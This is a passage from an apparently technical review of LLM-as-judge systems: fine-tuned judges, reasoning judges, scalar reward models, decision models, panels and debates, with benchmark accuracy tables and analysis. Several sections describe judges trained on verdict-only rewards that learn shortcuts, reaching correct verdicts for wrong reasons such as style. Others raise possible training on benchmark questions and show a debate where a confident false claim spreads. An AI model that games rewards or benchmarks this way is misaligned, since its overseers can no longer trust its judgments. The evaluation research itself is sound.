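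This shows fairly convincingly that the ability to write text added nothing on that test. It is weaker evidence of what fine-tuning does in general, because the test data resemble the training data. A shortcut that works on one will work on the other, so the test can't distinguish a judge that understands the answers from one that doesn't. The comparisons are also with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead of the base models before fine-tuning, so LLaMA-7B may never have had the abilities that PandaLM is supposed to have lost. Auto-J also scored 72.2% on PandaLM's test set, higher than PandaLM's own 69.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each judge is good only at its own task.

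The Skywork critics also don't fit the classifier explanation well. They output only a label, so they are literally classifiers, but they did far better than chance on JudgeBench. A narrow training set and a weak base model could cause most of the failures that Huang and colleagues found, whether or not the judge works as a classifier.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

Lai and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen3 models, once with a reward for the correct verdict alone and once with a reward that also depended on the reasoning (R-Align). Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the share of correct verdicts that were reached for the wrong reasons.

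| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 (45.8) | 82.7 (24.6) | 62.2 (45.2) |
| 8B, verdict rewarded | 72.9 (44.6) | 89.2 (25.9) | 63.7 (47.4) |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 (34.6) | 89.8 (21.7) | 63.6 (34.9) |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 (40.0) | 87.9 (20.1) | 65.2 (36.9) |
| 14B, verdict rewarded | 75.5 (46.9) | 88.1 (29.0) | 65.7 (45.7) |
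| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 (29.2) | 92.0 (14.6) | 65.7 (26.9) |

HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference measure agreement with human preferences. RewardBench 2 is closer to a test of correctness. Lai and colleagues split each of its questions into three pairs of answers, so guessing gets 50% and scores are much higher than in the usual four-answer format.

Training that rewarded the verdict raised the 8B model's accuracy by 6.5 points on RewardBench 2 but did not raise it on HelpSteer3, even though the training data included HelpSteer3 examples. A judge that had overfitted to its training task should have gained more on HelpSteer3 than on RewardBench 2. The same training raised the 14B model's accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any of the three tests.

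The choice of base model can matter as much as the training. Qwen3-14B, with no training as a judge, scored about the same as RM-R1-Qwen-32B, a trained judge more than twice its size. RM-R1-Qwen-32B scored 75.1%, 87.1% and 65.6% on the three tests.

The figures in brackets support a narrower version of Huang and colleagues' argument. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because of its bullet points. A reward based only on the verdict gives this judgment full marks. After training with such a reward, the 14B model reached a larger share of its correct verdicts for the wrong reasons on all three tests.

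R-Align gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that the reasoning matches a reference explanation. This reduced the share of wrong reasons everywhere and raised the 14B model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 92.0%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, so the R-Align judges had information from a much stronger model that the other judges lacked. Gemini 3 Pro also decided which reasons counted as wrong in the final tests, which favours judges trained to reason as it does. There can be several good reasons for preferring an answer, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could penalise valid ones.

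*RightDiff* reports the same problem and a similar remedy. Its judge lists the differences between the answers, marks which of them matter, turns those into criteria, applies the criteria to both answers, and only then gives a verdict. It first learns this format by imitating 50,000 examples from a much larger Qwen model, and then learns by reinforcement on 5,000 pairs. The reward is

R = R_out × (1/K) Σ s,

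where R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, K is the number of reference reasons, and each s rates from 0 to 1 how well one of the judge's points matches a reference reason. If there are two reference reasons and the judge finds one of them exactly, a correct verdict earns 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the analysis.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. *RightDiff* averages the accuracy over both answer orders, so a contradictory pair earns half a point.

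| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then verdict rewarded | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then verdict and reasons rewarded | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has a more attractive style. Rewarding the verdict alone helped slightly on RewardBench and hurt on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the judge had learned to rely on style. The differences are small, but together with Lai and colleagues' results they suggest that reinforcement learning on verdicts can teach a judge shortcuts even when it writes out its reasoning.

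*RightDiff* also compares its judge with others that share the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 82.2 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| FARE | 85.5 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 59.2 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 59.2 |
| RightDiff | 86.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 |

The comparison has no score for untrained Qwen3-8B on either test, so it ranks the trained judges but can't show how much training improved any of them. *RightDiff* also claims to beat leading proprietary judges, but the ones it tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. GPT-4o was also slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 86.7%.

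The mathematics column is the most relevant to correctness pairs, and JudgeLRM leads RightDiff there by more than 10 points. RightDiff's judge ran with its reasoning mode off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and its fixed format uses most of those tokens to describe and weigh differences. This seems to help in conversation, where JudgeLRM is barely above chance, but it leaves little room to work out which solution is correct.

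## Reward models and decision models, which score without writing

A judge such as JudgeLRM generates text before its verdict and can use that text to work out the answer. A scalar reward model has to do everything while it reads, before its final layer outputs the score r. During training the model scores both answers in a pair, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_correct − r_wrong),

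where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. (With ordinary preference data, the preferred answer takes the place of the correct one.)

For the counting question, scores of 2.1 for Answer A and 1.3 for Answer B imply a probability of 0.69 that A is better, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the correct answer, A, would get a probability of 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. Training raises the correct answer's score relative to the other in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct answer. This adjustment is more than twice as strong in the second case (0.69 against 0.31). Once the correct answer leads by 3 points, it falls to 0.05, so pairs the model already ranks well have little further effect on training.

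Scoring the answers separately rules out any effect of their order, but the model can't explain a score or spend longer on a harder question. To mark Answer B down, it has to detect that B rounds 6.67 the wrong way in a single pass over the answer. Detecting an error in a program would be harder, because a program usually contains only instructions, without worked steps like B's, and the model would have to trace what they do.

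Running a scalar model again doesn't help, because it returns the same number every time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, replace the final layer with one that starts from random noise and refines it into a score, so repeated runs give a spread of scores. They argue that one number can't represent an answer on which people reasonably disagree. For correctness pairs, a wide spread might flag an answer the model is unsure about, but more samples can't supply a calculation that the first reading missed, because every score depends on the same internal state.

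### The reward models of 2024

Tan and colleagues ran five reward models on JudgeBench. The table gives the number of pairs each judged correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reward model | Knowledge (of 154) | Reasoning (of 98) | Maths (of 56) | Coding (of 42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92 | 65 | 47 | 21 | 64.29% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 96 | 68 | 37 | 21 | 63.43% |
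| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 63 | 43 | 21 | 62.29% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87 | 60 | 40 | 21 | 59.43% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 97 | 52 | 36 | 23 | 59.43% |

Four of the five models scored exactly 50% on the 42 coding pairs, the average that random scoring would produce, and the fifth got only two more pairs right. One such result on so few pairs would mean little, but five make it fairly likely that these models couldn't tell a working program from a broken one. The results may not be independent, though, because models with similar training data may share their mistakes.

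Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29%, while its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 40.86% as a prompted judge. Strict scoring probably accounts for most of this gap, since the prompted Llama might score about 61% with half credit. Tan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger model's answers. Their claim may still be true, because 62.29% is well above chance for a reward model.

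The five totals differ by at most 17 pairs, although the largest model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Tan and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, such as HelpSteer2 and Skywork's public collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and suggest that data quality matters more than model size. Their results do suggest that size mattered little, but the role of data is an inference, because no two of the five models have the same base model and different training data.

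### Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork's next series, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, comes much closer to testing that idea. Its developers kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and changed the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training.

The selection started from a small set of pairs whose labels people had checked. The checkers could use search engines and other tools, and for programs they had a language model run the code. The developers then trained a reward model and looked for labelled pairs on which it was wrong or unsure. For each one they retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where

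k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5,

and p is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled answer. With p = 0.69, as in the counting example, they would retrieve three similar pairs. If the model had ranked the answers the wrong way round, they would retrieve eight. Several strong language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, and language models and the best reward model processed the rest without human help. A reward model trained this way can learn from checks that it couldn't perform itself, such as running a program.

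The table compares JudgeBench scores for Skywork's older and newer reward models.

| Series | Base model | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Older (v0.2) | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% |
| Older (v0.2) | Gemma 2 27B | 66.5% |
| V2 | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% |
| V2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.2% |
| V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% |
| V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 67.6% |
| V2 | Qwen3 1.7B | 72.9% |
| V2 | Qwen3 4B | 69.5% |
| V2 | Qwen3 8B | 73.4% |

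These figures appear to be equally weighted averages of the four category scores, not accuracy over all 350 pairs. The same table lists GPT-4o at 59.8%, the average of its four category scores in the 2024 comparison, whereas its accuracy over all pairs was 56.57%. Equal weighting makes a coding pair count nearly four times as much as a knowledge pair. This weighting may also explain why Li and colleagues measured 71.1% for the Qwen3 8B version on all 350 pairs.

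With the same base model and type of loss, the newer Llama 3.1 8B model scored 17 points higher than the older one. Going from 8 to 27 billion parameters in the older series added less than 4 points. The smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the old 27B model. These results support the importance of data better than the 2024 results did, but they don't separate quality from quantity, since the new training set is over 300 times larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the improvement to both. Size still seems to matter when the data are the same, because the V2 models built on Llama improve from 65.0% at 1B to 80.0% at 8B.

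Changing the loss has achieved less. Other developers trained variants of Skywork's older 27B model with modified losses, but none of the variants in the paper's comparison matched the original's average score across seven tests.

### Whether the training data overlap with the test

Some of the 17 points could come from training on the test. JudgeBench had been public for nine months when *Skywork-Reward-V2* appeared. Its training data, from more than 40 public sources, could include the test pairs or the same questions with different answers. Tan and colleagues suspected a similar problem with RewardBench, where the strongest reward models scored up to 97% on the maths and coding parts. Developers often train reward models on PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths pairs.

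Results on the correctness part of PPE give a little evidence against this explanation. The V2 model built on Qwen3 8B scored 75.1% there, compared with about 62% for the two older Skywork models. That gain is larger than the same model's gain on JudgeBench, so leaked JudgeBench pairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But PPE is also public, and both tests draw on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, so overlap between those questions and Skywork's training data could raise both scores. New pairs built from questions that were unpublished when Skywork collected its data would be a much better test.

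Even with the new data, a reward model does far better when the verdict doesn't depend on a calculation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the Qwen3 8B version scored 94.0% on RewardBench, second among 17 judges, but only roughly matched GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench. It also often chose the wrong answer when that answer was written more elaborately, scoring 70.6% on such pairs in RM-Bench, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6.

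### How decision models work

A decision model also reads its input once and writes nothing, but it takes instructions. The user sends the material in named fields, such as the request and the two responses, along with a question that specifies the type of answer. JEV, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026, accepts questions that call for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on an ordered scale. It returns a probability for each possible answer.

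An ordinary language model can produce the same kind of output. Subramanian did this with Qwen3.5-4B-Base by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and reading the model's probabilities for the first token of each option. If the model gave "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, rescaling them to add up to 1 would give 0.75 and 0.25.

The developer of Kev-4B started from the same base model and trained a small set of additional parameters and a new output layer for choosing among the options. The training data included public classification datasets, policy records and consumer complaints, but no human preferences between answers, so overlap with the tests is much less of a concern than for Skywork's reward models. Accuracy rose from 60.9% for the base model to 66.6% for Kev-4B on JudgeBench, and from 49.9% to 71.8% on LLMBar, which tests instruction following. These gains suggest that a decision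 model can become a somewhat better judge without training on judgments.

A decision model usually compares both answers in one request, so their order can affect its verdict. Li and colleagues found that JEV 1.13 was right on 81.9% of JudgeBench pairs when the correct answer came second and 75.5% when it came first. Its overall score was 78.6%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6.

To find out where this gap came from, they grouped questions from several tests by the skill involved.

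| Skill | JEV 1.13 | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Checking facts against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

JEV also trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code and 14.3 on maths. Li and colleagues conclude that JEV keeps up when the verdict is evident from the text but falls behind when the judge has to work it out. The results by difficulty are consistent with this. JEV scored 99.8% on the easiest items, which 13 other language-model judges all got right. On the JudgeBench pairs that six to nine of those judges got wrong, it trailed GPT-6 by 42.2 points.

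### Fourteen decision models on the same pairs

Subramanian's November 2026 study shows how much of this depends on the particular decision model. Subramanian chose its 14 models in two stages, using rules stated in advance. The first stage took the best available model and a range of sizes from S1MB, a leaderboard for decision models that has no judging tasks. In the second stage, Subramanian sent 100 trial requests from JudgeBench to each of the 30 other decision models on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. Subramanian kept those that responded reliably and would cost at most $4 to run on the full set of tests.

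The models weren't selected for their accuracy in the trial, so the selection rule itself shouldn't have inflated the JudgeBench scores. The rule excluded several models that rank higher on general leaderboards, because OpenRouter didn't offer them and they were too large to run locally. There may therefore be better decision models than these 14.

The table gives the models' percentage accuracy with and without a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. The scores without a reference are order-averaged.

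| Model | Parameters | JudgeBench | With reference | RewardBench 2 | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | not published | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| DReX-Max | 27B | 83.7 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 81.8 |
| JEV 1.14 | not published | 82.3 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27B | 81.1 | 93.1 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Mercury-Decide | not published | 79.7 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| d1 | not published | 77.6 | 92.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
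| DReX v2.0 | 35B | 77.4 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Span-02 | 26B | 77.1 | 87.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Clef | 27B | 76.0 | 91.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | not published | 74.6 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5B | 70.0 | 91.4 | 64.3 | 74.1 |
| DReX v1.5 | 9B | 69.1 | 90.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Clef-flash | 9B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| Kev-4B | 4B | 66.6 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 68.5 |

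Without a reference, JudgeBench accuracy ranges from 66.6% to 84.6%. The four models known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters score lowest, so size appears to matter. But the three 27B models range from 76.0% to 83.7%, and that difference must come from their base models or training.

The top scores are high for judges that generate no text. d1-ultra changed its verdict on 9.1% of the pairs when the answers were swapped, so its score under strict scoring would be roughly 80%, close to the 80.86% that o3-mini reached at high reasoning effort. But JudgeBench was two years old by then, and training on its questions may have helped d1-ultra.

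Five models (DReX-Max, d1-ultra, Mercury-Decide, JEV 1.14 and pplx-decider) were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on five tests. In this setting GPT-5.6, like the decision models, couldn't write anything before its verdict. The models may still have differed in accuracy, because Subramanian corrected for 130 comparisons in this group, and no difference could count as significant unless the strongest result had a p-value below 0.05/130, or about 0.0004. On RewardBench 2, pplx-decider was 6.4 points behind GPT-5.6 and still counted as indistinguishable. The evidence of similar accuracy is more convincing for DReX-Max and d1-ultra, which were never more than 2 points behind.

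Splitting the judgment into smaller questions didn't close the gap between decision models and reasoning judges. With a checklist, the decision models assessed each answer on six general points, such as whether every calculation was correct, and on three to six points that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for the question. This raised LLMBar accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models. On JudgeBench the changes ranged from −3 to +4 points and none of the gains was statistically significant, since asking whether every calculation is correct doesn't help a model that can't check them.

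### Where the gain from a reference comes from

GPT-5.6's short solution serves as a reference answer and supplies the missing work. The decision model receives this solution together with one answer at a time, and gives the probability that the two agree. If the reference for the counting question is 47, the model might return 0.97 for Answer A and 0.03 for Answer B.

The eleven models that reached 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench with these references scored between 69.1% and 84.6% without them. DReX v1.5 gained 21.2 points and d1-ultra gained 8.8, leaving them only 3.1 points apart. The simplest explanation for this convergence is that the models get their accuracy from GPT-5.6, which scored 93.1% when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning.

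Six decision models with reference solutions beat GPT-5.6 without reasoning by 7 to 9 points. This is less surprising than it sounds, because GPT-5.6 had written those solutions with reasoning. Subramanian didn't give the same references to GPT-5.6 in its non-reasoning mode, and didn't test references from a weaker model, which would presumably be wrong more often and produce smaller gains.

References also helped Kev-4B with code, but it remained further behind Claude Opus 5.5 there than on reasoning and maths. Its score on JudgeBench's coding pairs rose from 57% to 79%, while Opus with reasoning scored 98%. On the reasoning and maths pairs, Kev-4B reached 93% and 91% with references, close to Opus's 96% and 92%.

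### Why references lower some scores

On RewardBench 2, references raised the scores of ten models and lowered those of DReX-Max, d1-ultra, JEV and Mercury-Decide, though Mercury-Decide's loss of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The category scores for Kev-4B, one of the ten that gained, suggest why references help some models and hurt others.

| Category | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
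| Safety | 57% | 95% |
| Maths | 45% | 80% |
| Factuality | 47% | 67% |
| Focus | 93% | 70% |
| Precise instruction following | 45% | 28% |

Many of these questions have no single correct answer, so agreement with a reference is the wrong thing to check. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of tides in exactly three sentences, all four answers may agree with the reference about the Moon's gravity while only one has three sentences. Comparing the answers with the reference wouldn't help the judge pick that one. Kev-4B scores 28% in this category, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

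Kev-4B still gained overall because it had been weak in safety, maths and factuality. A stronger model has less to gain in those categories and can lose just as much in the other two. This is an inference, because the study breaks down the reference results by category only for Kev-4B, but the overall scores fit it well. The four models that lost accuracy had the four highest scores without a reference (81.7% to 87.0%). Every model that started at 77.7% or lower gained, including pplx-decider, the one strong model to benefit, which started at 76.3%.

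## Panels and debates between several models

Models on a panel judge separately, while models in a debate read each other's arguments before judging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues introduced PoLL, a well-known panel of three models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. According to *SLMJury*, the PoLL study showed that a varied panel of small models can outperform one large judge. Debate has done poorly in most tests, but few of them isolate the effect of the discussion.

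### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), so the panel scores 78.4%. In general, if each judge is right with probability p, the panel is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority vote is right more often than a single judge when p is above one half and less often when p is below it. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the panel is right 35.2% of the time.

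Real judges often fail on the same pairs. Suppose all three judges give the same verdict on a share c of the pairs, as if two had copied the third, and judge the rest independently. The panel's accuracy is then 78.4 − 8.4c per cent, which falls to 70%, the accuracy of a single judge, when c is 1.

A panel's gain over a single judge can disappear even if no judge copies another. Suppose all three judges recognise the correct answer on the same 40% of pairs and guess independently at random on the rest. Each judge scores 70%, but the majority of three random guesses is right half the time, so the panel also scores 70%. The table compares four panels whose members all score 70% individually.

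| How the members' errors are distributed | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent, with the same chance of error on every pair | 78.4% |
| Same verdict on half the pairs, independent on the rest | 74.2% |
| All recognise the same 40% of pairs and guess on the rest | 70.0% |
| All right on the same half of the pairs, and right 40% of the time on the other half | 67.6% |

In the last case, the hard pairs are misleading, and voting makes the verdicts on them worse. Correctness pairs probably include many like this, because other models may also accept a mistake that one strong model makes.

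Weak judges can also make a panel less accurate than its best judge. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time.

### Panels in SAGE and SLMJury

Feng and colleagues tested two panels on SAGE, their consistency test. The stronger panel was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the weaker one was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives the share of pairs that received contradictory verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped (IPI).

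| Panel | Answers from | Best member | Panel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | six models (easy) | 0.072 | 0.067 | 7% |
| Stronger | one model (hard) | 0.250 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Weaker | six models (easy) | 0.133 | 0.116 | 13% |
| Weaker | one model (hard) | 0.415 | 0.400 | 4% |

TOV, the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking, fell by 2% to 15%. Both panels beat their best member on every measure, but only slightly on the hard half.

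The stronger panel's gain there is about 49 of 9,750 pairs, and some of it may be noise. When Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen judges ten times each, the IPI had a standard deviation of about 0.0015 for one and 0.0026 for the other. If the Gemini models vary as much, two runs would typically differ by 0.002 to 0.004, not far below the panel's gain of 0.005.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, since a user may not know in advance which member is best. The three members of the weaker panel averaged 0.459 on the hard half, so the panel had 13% fewer contradictions than a member picked at random. These results don't show that a panel is more accurate, since SAGE measures only consistency.

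*SLMJury* measures accuracy, but on an easier task. It tests 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge receives a question, the correct solution (or just the final answer if the dataset has no worked solution) and an answer from Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.1-8B, and classifies that answer as correct or incorrect. The questions come from eight datasets covering maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge makes 64,824 judgments, and a program determines the right verdicts by comparing final answers. The best judge, Phi-4, reached 89.55% accuracy with verdicts of at most ten tokens.

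*SLMJury* then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel, made up of Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 points (39 judgments) higher than Phi-4 alone. This gain is half the standard error of a single score (0.12 points), and it is the best result from ten panels. Three of the panels beat their best member, by at most 0.06 points, and the other seven scored 0.14 to 0.68 points below theirs.

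If the errors of the best panel's members were independent, it would have scored about 96.8%, so nearly all of their errors must be shared. *SLMJury* explains this with a formula for the variance of a panel's error,

(1/K) ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of members, ε is each member's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 1, the variance is the same as for one judge. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a gain, however. For the panel that recognises 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest, ρ is only 0.29 and the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.11, but the accuracy stays at 70%.

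Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the five best judges all scored between 87.8% and 88.0%. They had the correct answer in front of them, so checking whether the student chose it should have been easy. The program counts an answer as wrong if it can't find the student's final choice, which could give several good judges the same "error". In 60–65% of the top three judges' errors, the judge accepted an answer that the program had marked wrong, which fits this explanation. *SLMJury* attributes these errors to a tendency to accept answers, and says that the program may mislabel only a small fraction of problems. If the program mislabels more than that, even a perfect panel couldn't score much above 90%.

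### ChatEval on JudgeBench

The only debate in the 2024 comparison was ChatEval, which Tan and colleagues ran with two GPT-4o instances. The next table compares it with one GPT-4o using the Vanilla prompt, by the number of pairs each judged correctly under strict scoring. These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Pairs | One GPT-4o (Vanilla) | ChatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
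| Knowledge | 154 | 68 | 50 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 47 | 31 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 37 | 25 |
| Coding | 42 | 26 | 13 |
| All | 350 | 178 (50.86%) | 119 (34.00%) |

ChatEval did worse than the single judge in every category, and the total difference of 59 pairs is too large to be due to chance. ChatEval also used more computation, so giving the single judge more could only have widened the gap.

But the two judges differed in more than the discussion. ChatEval can declare a tie, and its averaging may turn disagreements into ties. If General Public gives Answer A an 8 and Answer B a 7, and Critic gives them 7 and 8, both answers average 7.5. Strict scoring gives no credit for a tie in both orders. A judge that picked A, B or a tie at random would score about 33%, close to ChatEval's 34%, but this doesn't prove that ChatEval was guessing. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of its 231 failures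 were ties or contradictions. If all of them were, half credit for each would raise its score to about 67%.

The roles, especially the Critic's attention to good writing, could also have lowered the score. *SLMJury* found that a role can change a judge's accuracy a lot even without debate. Accuracy fell from 86.79% to 76.59% when Llama-3.1-8B was told to be lenient, and from 87.61% to 75.70% when Phi-4-mini was told to be strict and reasoned at length. The best judges hardly changed (Qwen3-14B moved by about 0.1 points under the lenient role), so it isn't clear how GPT-4o would respond.

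Unlike the Arena-Hard prompt, ChatEval doesn't require the model to solve the problem first. This may help explain why ChatEval trails GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt, which judged 198 pairs correctly. The missing step can't explain the gap between ChatEval and Vanilla, because Vanilla doesn't have that step either and doesn't let the model write any reasoning.

Testing the effect of debate itself would require two controls, a single GPT-4o that scores the answers with ChatEval's roles and scale, and the average of two such judges that haven't read each other's messages. Without those controls, the 34% shows only that this version of ChatEval is a poor judge of correctness pairs. It may still suit other tasks, since *SLMJury* notes that the original ChatEval study found that debate improved open-ended evaluation, where fluent writing is a more reasonable criterion.

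### Debate and consistency

Feng and colleagues ran ChatEval on SAGE with three instances of one Qwen3 model, in the roles of Critic, Psychologist and Scientist. The table gives the share of contradictory pairs at two model sizes for this panel, for a single judge that wrote only a verdict, and for a single judge that explained its reasoning first.

| Model | Answers | One judge, verdict only | One judge, with explanation | ChatEval |
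|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | easy | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B | hard | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B | easy | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B | hard | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.518 |

Debate made Qwen3-4B much less consistent. On the hard half, its inconsistency score was 0.651, close to the 0.667 expected from a judge that picks A, B or a tie at random on every call.

Feng and colleagues report that debate reduced Qwen3-30B's contradictions on the hard half by 20%, from 0.649 to 0.518. Their baseline figures for the debates match those of the judge that wrote only a verdict, a format in which Qwen3-30B was unusually inconsistent. When the same model also explained its verdict, it scored 0.413. Compared with that score, debate increased its contradictions by 25%. The judge that explains its verdict seems the better baseline, since the models in a debate also write out their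 reasons.

Feng and colleagues also tried one round of debate instead of two, replaced the Psychologist with a member of the general public, and had the members speak simultaneously instead of in turn. Every version was less consistent than the single judge. This makes it less likely that a single setting caused the result, but all the versions still had members play roles and combined their judgments, as ChatEval does.

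### Debates with the correct solution supplied

*SLMJury* uses a different procedure, called Reflect-Critique-Refine. Three agents judge the student's answer independently, then criticise each other's reasoning and revise their verdicts for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as they all agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides. Some debates use three copies of one model with different amounts of randomness, and others use three different models. The table gives the accuracy of the seven debates that ran at the standard limit of 8,192 tokens, and of each debate's best member judging alone at the same limit.

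| Members | Best member alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.81% | 87.04% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.61% | 86.92% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.91% | 78.01% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 76.37% | 75.59% |
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 65.53% | 62.96% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81% | 84.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96% | 83.89% |

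Every debate scored lower than its best member, by 0.69 to 3.29 points, although it used at least three times as many calls. With this many judgments, chance can't explain the losses. The two mixed debates did slightly better than the average of their members (83.6% and 82.5%), so they would still help a user who couldn't tell which member was best.

When the debaters were copies of a single model, part of the loss may come from their temperature settings (a higher temperature makes the output more random). Qwen3-4B judged alone at a temperature of 0.6, while its copies in the debate ran at 0, 0.4 and 0.9. Phi-4-mini judged alone at 0, while two of its three copies ran at higher temperatures.

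Debate also has little to add on this task because the agents already have the correct answer and don't need to work it out together. A weak agent therefore has more chances to confuse the others than to supply something they lack. *SLMJury* similarly suggests that a yes-or-no verdict gives agents too little to discuss, though it tested debates only between models of up to 4 billion parameters, not between its best judges. These results are good evidence against using this debate procedure to check answers against a known solution, but weaker evidence about using it to judge hard pairs that have no known solution.

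### How a debate spreads mistakes

In the debate between copies of Qwen3-4B, when all three agents were right at the start, the judgment stayed right because agreement ends the discussion. When the agents disagreed at first, wrong arguments led the correct agent to abandon its verdict in 35–40% of cases. *SLMJury* attributes this to the critique step, in which an agent faces two opposing arguments and becomes less certain of its own verdict.

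That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent outnumbered two to one would have lost a simple vote anyway. A debate is less accurate than a vote only if it overturns more correct majorities than wrong ones. Suppose the agents split two to one on 100 judgments and the majority is right on 60 of them. A vote gets 60 right. If the discussion overturns 15 of those and corrects 5 of the other 40, the debate gets 50 right. *SLMJury* doesn't report how many majorities of each kind were overturned. It also doesn't report the accuracy of the first-round vote, which would show directly whether the discussion did any harm.

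One transcript published by Feng and colleagues shows how a mistake spreads. The question is about tektites, glassy objects formed by meteorite impacts, and the better answer links some of them to the Chicxulub impact 66 million years ago. The first agent, Alice, wrongly claims that there is no scientific evidence for this link. Bob, the psychologist, accepts the claim and adds that the other answer is easier to understand. Carol also accepts it and suggests only a small wording change. In the second round, Alice supports her view by citing the agreement of "Alice, Bob, and Carol", and the debate ends with the wrong verdict.

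Feng and colleagues see two problems here. The first is persuasion, because Alice's confident, technical language makes a false claim sound authoritative. The second is anchoring, because later speakers add reasons for the first opinion instead of checking it. They also argue that debates become repetitive, which makes the useful arguments harder to find. In a second transcript, about the performance of old graphics cards, Bob at one point writes that he agrees with Bob, and the last three messages mostly repeat the first three.

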